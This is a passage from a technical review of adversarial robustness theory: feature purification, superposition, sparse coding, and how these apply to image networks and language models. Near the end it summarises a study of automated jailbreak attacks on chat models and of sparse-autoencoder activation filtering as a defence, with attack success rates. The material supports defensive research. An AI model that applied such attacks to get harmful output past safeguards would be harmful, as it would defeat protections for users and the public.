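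Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in hidden layers, where the true features are unknown. They used ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs, either on clean images or adversarially at ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each of the network's four stages. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, here eight times as many as the layer has dimensions, and reconstructs the layer's output from a few of them.

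With 8, 16 or 32 active features, the autoencoders reconstructed layer activations more accurately for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence of less superposition and say they know of no other change that could lower the error. But adversarial training might also concentrate a layer's activity in fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. Feature purification could have the same effect by removing many weak responses. It's also unclear which network the dictionaries were trained on, because the paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048, which match ResNet-50, while those of ResNet-18 are 64 to 512.

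A second test better distinguishes interference from dense mixtures. In the attack on dense mixtures described earlier, closed gates stay closed, so the number of active features barely changes. An attack that uses interference should activate many additional features. Gorton and Lewis counted active autoencoder features on 100,000 images per condition. Under PGD, the number rose from 36 to 40 in the first layer and from 126 to 351 in the last stage.

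That favours interference, at least late in the network. But the one-step attack raised the last stage's count only from 126 to 128, so if that attack also fooled the network, it did so without activating many more features. Comparing PGD with random noise of the same size would show whether any unfamiliar input activates more features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't directly change superposition in real networks, so they can't measure how much of the vulnerability it causes.

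### Classifiers that filter out weak features

If networks are fragile because weak responses to many features add up, removing those responses before classification should help. Tests can easily overestimate the benefit, because the gates that remove the responses provide no gradient for an attack to follow when they are closed, a problem that Elhage and colleagues encountered in their toy models. Researchers therefore need attacks designed for the defence, or attacks that need no gradient, such as Square Attack, a random search included in AutoAttack.

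When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues adapted their attack to their filter, accuracy on handwritten 3s and 7s fell by less than three points, so most of the filter's benefit was real. Sulam and colleagues' certificates hold against every attack, but only within small radii.

There is less evidence that the account fits photographs. Sulam and colleagues found positive encoder gaps on CIFAR-10, but an attack can still change the prediction through the active columns. Kouni's unfolded networks don't classify images. Steunou's sparse principal components have no gates, so any improvement from them isn't evidence for gating.

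Thresholding that works on digits may not work on colour photographs, because the faint texture it removes may help identify the object.

### Noise that networks classify with confidence

Another explanation starts from the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network assigns the class a probability above 90%. They then measure how widely the samples spread, using the participation ratio

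(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

where each λ_j is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is close to 1 if nearly all the variance lies in one direction, and equals the number of dimensions if it is the same in all of them.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a clean-trained network on CIFAR-10, but only about 10 for photographs of one class. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had ratios above 135,000 out of 150,528, both for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of gibberish. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that if a class fills nearly all of image space, every photograph lies close to it, so a small perturbation can move the photograph into that class.

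The test used 18 networks with different levels of robustness. As predicted, the more robust networks had lower ratios and were further from random noise, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250. Most samples looked like noise. Only a few classes with low ratios in the most robust networks gave recognisable images, such as a horse, a dog and a deer.

These correlations are partly a consequence of the sampling method. The search starts from random noise, which already spreads in nearly every direction. A fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a small change to the noise, so its samples keep that spread, whereas a robust network needs a larger change, which replaces more of the noise. The ratio therefore partly measures robustness itself. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose confidence in correctly classified test images is often only 60–70%.

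A simple geometric model in the paper, which represents each class as an ellipsoid, supports the general idea, but its distances are larger than those of real attacks. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. That is a distance of about 7, four times the length of an attack that shifts every pixel value by 8/255.

Exponential misalignment is compatible with feature purification. Salvatore and colleagues followed gradients from random images, as did Allen-Zhu and Li, and both groups found noise with clean-trained networks and some recognisable shapes with robust ones. Dense mixtures would help explain why a clean-trained network needs so little change to the image to become confident, whereas the dimension of the confident set doesn't explain how training produced that set.

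### Sparse gradients and the choice of norm

Adversarially trained networks also tend to have sparse saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) derives this sparsity without assuming that the data are sparse, so sparse maps alone should not count as evidence for purification.

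To a first approximation, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size τ changes the output by τ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training against such perturbations therefore penalises that sum, which favours sparse gradients. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have almost the same Euclidean length, but their sums are 1 and 1.42.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. As the numbers of neurons and training examples grow, and the radius and weight decay shrink at matching rates, some sequence of the best networks approaches a classifier with the lowest possible clean loss. Among such classifiers, it has the smallest combined penalty on the gradient and on a measure of the network's complexity. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training that coincides with the usual method only for particular losses. In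 both this theorem and Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, adversarial training is a way of choosing between classifiers that fit clean data equally well.

In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ℓ∞ adversarial training made gradients smaller and sparser, even at small radii, where there was little loss of clean accuracy. ℓ2 adversarial training didn't make gradients sparser by one of the measures used, which compares a gradient's ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. This fits the account, because ℓ2 adversarial training penalises the gradient's Euclidean length and doesn't favour sparse gradients.

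A gradient can be sparse in pixels but not in features, or the reverse, because one feature, such as a long edge, covers many pixels. So sparse saliency maps are not evidence that a network has pure features. But Allen-Zhu and Li mainly used ℓ2 attacks and measured sparsity in learned filters, so the choice of norm can't explain their reconstructions.

### What photographs have and the generator lacks

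The generator draws its features independently, but features in photographs are correlated. Wheels tend to appear with headlights, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The participation ratio measures roughly how many directions the data vary in. If every entry of z has the same variance, the generator's inputs have a ratio of d because, although each input is sparse, together they vary equally in all d directions. Photographs from a single CIFAR-10 class have a ratio of about 10 in 3,072 dimensions.

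This difference affects the proofs. Each neuron receives small contributions from features it isn't tuned to, and the proofs require these to mostly cancel. When features occur together, they can add up instead, even on clean images. Unequal variances also make fragility possible without dense mixtures, as in the earlier example of Gaussian clouds that spread more in some directions than others. Allen-Zhu and Li expect that mixtures learned from photographs may have other structure besides density, because natural images have much richer structure than sparsity.

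The generator also has an unrealistic symmetry, in which an input and its negative are equally likely and have opposite labels. The photographic negative of a cat still shows a cat, and such negatives are rare in ordinary data.

An edge can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a dictionary for whole images needs a separate column for each position. Two copies of a broad edge that are one pixel apart overlap heavily, so their columns are far from orthogonal. A neuron tuned to one copy will also respond to the other, even in a layer with plenty of dimensions.

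Finally, objects have parts, which have smaller parts. Deep networks build up features over many layers, whereas the generator adds all its features directly to the input. Allen-Zhu and Li hope to extend their proof to purification at several levels, and their retraining experiment suggests that later layers need purification too. But such a proof would also have to bound how much a perturbation grows through the network, because a change that is tiny in the pixels may be large by the last layers.

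## How well the account fits text

Allen-Zhu and Li present sparse coding as a natural model of text as well as images, but they ran their experiments on photographs. Their theorems would apply to text only if text were a sparse sum of features with roughly the properties the proofs require, and if an adversary could change a text slightly without changing its meaning.

In one sense, text is sparser than any photograph. A network receives each word as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that word and a 0 in the entry for every other word in the vocabulary. The dictionary M is then the identity matrix, and a gap separates absent features from active ones because no entry lies between 0 and 1. This gap also prevents an adversary from making small changes, so researchers have looked for sparsity in the vectors that networks learn from text.

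### Word vectors as sums of a few topics

A word embedding represents each word as a vector of a few hundred numbers, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. The vector for "tie", for example, combines vectors for clothing, sports results and electrical wiring.

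"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" writes each 300-dimensional word vector as Mz plus an error, where z has at most five nonzero entries. All words share the dictionary M, which has about 2,000 columns, called atoms of discourse. The words closest to an atom usually form a recognisable topic, such as social media, horse racing or orchestras.

One test of the idea merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and learned new vectors for them. With ten merged pairs, the vector predicted from the two original words had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the learned one. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was above 0.7. For real ambiguous words, the cosine between a word's vector and the space spanned by its dictionary senses was 0.72 to 0.76. For a word with three senses, a random vector would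 score about 0.1.

This is good evidence that a word's vector is a sum over its senses, but weaker evidence that word vectors follow the sparse coding model. The limit of five atoms was a choice, made because higher limits often added atoms that looked like noise. Even with five, the last one or two were often wrong, and one of the atoms for "tie" was about opera singers. But runs from different random starting points found largely the same atoms, so the dictionary is not arbitrary.

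Several of the generator's other assumptions fail. There are about seven atoms per dimension, so their directions must overlap. Most coefficients are positive, whereas the proofs assume that z and −z are equally likely. The proof that adversarial training beats clean training requires about 13 to 21 active features out of 2,000, ignoring constants, but here only five are active. These sums also describe single words, while a classifier usually reads whole sentences. Arora and colleagues suggest that the topic at a given point in a text combines three or four atoms, but they leave this for future work.

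### Sparse features inside language models

A language model turns each word into a new vector at every layer, taking the surrounding words into account. Researchers try to split such a vector h into readable features with sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis also used on image networks. The autoencoder first computes a sparse code z and then rebuilds h from it:

z = φ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Mz + c

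Here W, M, b and c are learned, and φ sets most entries to zero. φ can be a ReLU or a function that keeps only the k largest entries. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

The number of active features depends heavily on how the autoencoder is trained. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) used five autoencoders for the same layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Each had about 16,000 features, but the average number active ranged from 11 to 310. Allen-Zhu and Li's proven range for the number of active features depends on d, which in their main setting is both the number of features and the number of dimensions. The Gemma layer has only 3,584 dimensions, so it is unclear which figure to use. If d is the number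 of features, the range is about 25 to 48, and one of the five autoencoders falls inside it. If d is the number of dimensions, the range is about 15 to 26, and none does.

Sparse autoencoders also have known faults:

- Some features are "dead", meaning that no input activates them.
- The reconstruction is imperfect, and Saiyed and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the errors shifted meaning in systematic ways.
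- Researchers disagree about whether the features are the right units at all, as *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. That paper studies a further problem, that the features may respond too weakly to some changes that matter for a task.

Even a perfect autoencoder would not show that the theorems apply to text. The theorems describe an adversary who directly changes a sparse input x. With text, the sparse vector is h, which the network computes. An adversary can change only the words, and the effect on h depends on all the earlier layers. The theorems could at most describe the layers after h, and only if the adversary could make small changes to h.

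### How stable the features are

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much changing one token (a word or part of a word) alters a sparse autoencoder's features. They compared the sets of most active features before and after the change in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. When the token was chosen to disrupt the features, only about 20–30% of the original set remained. In other tests, a single token could nearly double the overlap with the features of an unrelated text.

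Li, Srinivas and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on h to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a headline was about business. After the changes, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The researchers conclude that the language model's representation stays largely stable and that the autoencoder is fragile.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is mixed. The texts had only about 5 to 30 tokens, so one new token can change much of a text's meaning. Some features should then change too, even if the broad topic stays the same. The classifiers would not detect these changes, and they do not measure how far h moved.

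A test with synonyms is more informative. Replacing one word with a synonym left 66–73% of the most active features in place, although the meaning should hardly have changed. None of these replacements switched off any of the five most active features selected for each text, so the features that changed must have been less active ones.

We would expect this if many features lie close to their thresholds, where a slight change can switch them on or off. The generator has no such features because it leaves a gap between absent features and the weakest active ones. Measuring how often the inputs to the autoencoder's gates fall near the threshold would show whether language models have such a gap.

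### What counts as a small change to a text

Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, whatever the words mean. An ℓ2 ball around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence until its radius reaches √2, when it contains every sentence that differs in one word, including those in which "good" has become "bad". The ℓ2 norm cannot distinguish harmless changes from those that reverse the label.

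Many studies instead allow the adversary to replace words with similar ones. In *S-GBT* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, each word has up to eight possible replacements, taken from its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Film reviews in the IMDB data set average 239 words, so this rule allows up to 9²³⁹, or about 10²²⁸, versions of a review of that length.

Neighbours in an embedding space are not always synonyms. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in a network without adversarial training, probably because the two words fit the same grammatical contexts. Replacing a word with one of its neighbours can therefore change the true label of the text.

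Published robustness figures for text and images can also measure different things. *S-GBT* reports accuracy under attack only for texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, whereas the definition of robust accuracy used for images would also count the texts it already got wrong as errors. A network with 85% clean accuracy and 80% accuracy under attack by *S-GBT*'s measure has a robust accuracy of 68% (0.85 × 0.80) against that attack.

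Text classifiers, like image networks, can face a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses a training setting that favours one or the other, and the size of the trade-off depends on the network and the data set.

Images and text are harder to compare directly. In a small study, *Evasion Attacks* (2026), attacks on images greatly reduced a digit classifier's accuracy, while changes to text messages barely affected a spam filter's confidence. This doesn't show that text classifiers are more robust, because the researchers used the digit classifier's gradient to find its weaknesses but fixed the text changes in advance.

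### Adversarial training on embeddings

Another approach perturbs the embeddings instead of the words. If X is the list of embeddings for a text, the network receives X + δ, where the ℓ2 norm of δ is bounded. Because the embeddings are continuous, the gradient attacks used on images work without modification.

A network could make perturbations of any fixed radius harmless by learning very large embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to mean zero and variance one. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time, on film reviews. Their best method, virtual adversarial training, penalises the network when a perturbation changes its output, whether or not the output was correct. It reduced the error on unperturbed reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. The method needs no labels, so it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, which probably explains part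 of the gain. Random noise of a similar size helped less than adversarial perturbations.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, used adversarial training while adapting pre-trained language models to particular tasks. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger RoBERTa. On photographs, by contrast, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

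The gains on text may come mainly from reduced overfitting. RoBERTa's score rose by about 3.6 points on a grammar test with 8,500 training sentences, but by only 0.4 on a logical inference test with 393,000. However, BERT-base lost about a point on one of the smallest data sets. Adversarial training can also overfit on text. When Miyato and colleagues used only the labelled reviews, the network eventually became less resistant to perturbations on new reviews. Rice and colleagues later found the same problem with image networks.

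These results provide little evidence about robustness to changed words. Zhu and colleagues describe their adversary as strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can also produce vectors that match no word. This is true only if the radius is large enough to reach the embeddings of other words. In Miyato and colleagues' film-review network, each word's embedding has 256 numbers with variance one, so two random words are typically about 23 apart. The radius they used to compare networks was 5 for the entire review. A perturbation of that size could reach a few close neighbours of a word, but replacing one word with another would typically take a perturbation more than four times as long.

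Miyato and colleagues say that their training is not a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an adversary presumably can't change embeddings directly. Zhu and colleagues found that their method made the loss flatter around the original embeddings, which is evidence of robustness to changes in the embeddings, but not to edited text.

The higher clean accuracy is consistent with feature purification, which need not harm clean accuracy, but the theory doesn't predict an increase. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, clean training already leaves almost no clean error for adversarial training to reduce.

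### Filtering a language model's activations

Saiyed and colleagues came close to testing whether filtering out weak responses makes a language model more robust. They replaced h with the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ, so later layers received only the features that had passed the gates. They then ran automated attacks designed to make chat models produce harmful output. These attacks add text to a request, so they are not small perturbations in the theorems' sense.

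With filtering, the median attack success rate across six models fell from 55% to 19% for one kind of attack and from 19% to 10% for another, even though the attacks were adapted to the filtered models. Sparser codes gave more protection against attacks designed for the unfiltered model. On Gemma-2-9B, those attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with 11 active features and 21.2% of the time with 310.

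The gate account predicts this trend, but so does the simpler explanation that a sparser code keeps less information about the input, including the information an attack relies on. Adding the same amount of reconstruction error without gates would help distinguish the two. In some layers, the filter also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests when there was no attack, with a compliance rate of 23.9% in one late layer of a Llama model. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers judged whether an output was harmful.

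We also can't tell from the study whether attacks use dense mixtures. Saiyed and colleagues found that different attacks activated many of the same features, but they compared only the most active ones. A dense mixture would appear as slight changes to thousands of other features.

### The missing test of purification

None of the papers cited here tests for dense mixtures or feature purification in a language model. A two-class text classifier would be the easiest place to start. Researchers could train it on clean text, continue with adversarial training on its embeddings, and compare each neuron's weights before and after the adversarial training. The baseline would be a second copy of the classifier that continues training on clean text for the same length of time.

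The cosine between the old and new weights would not show what the training had removed, but the theory also predicts the direction of the change. In the sparse coding model, all dense mixtures point roughly along Mw*, and so does the average of yx. For a hidden layer, the corresponding direction is

u = average of y(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average of h over all texts. This can be computed without knowing the dictionary. In the numerical example with d = 10,000 and k = 50, a neuron with a dense mixture has a cosine of about 0.46 with this direction, and a pure neuron has one of 0.01. Purification should therefore cause a large drop in the neurons' cosines with u.

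A drop alone would not be enough, because u might mostly reflect one strong feature, such as general praise or criticism. A sparse autoencoder could show whether u is spread thinly over thousands of features. The features overlap, so even a pure neuron would respond weakly to many of them. Researchers would need to check whether the weak responses they measure are larger than overlap alone would produce.

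The same method is harder to apply to a model that predicts the next word. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which scores more than 128,000 possible tokens using a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each token would have its own direction u, and these directions would have to overlap.

With the two-class classifier, researchers could also test the cause directly by subtracting each neuron's component along u from the clean-trained network, without adversarial training. If dense mixtures are the main weakness, clean accuracy should barely change, while robust accuracy under embedding perturbations should rise sharply. Subtracting a component of the same size along a random direction should have no such effect.
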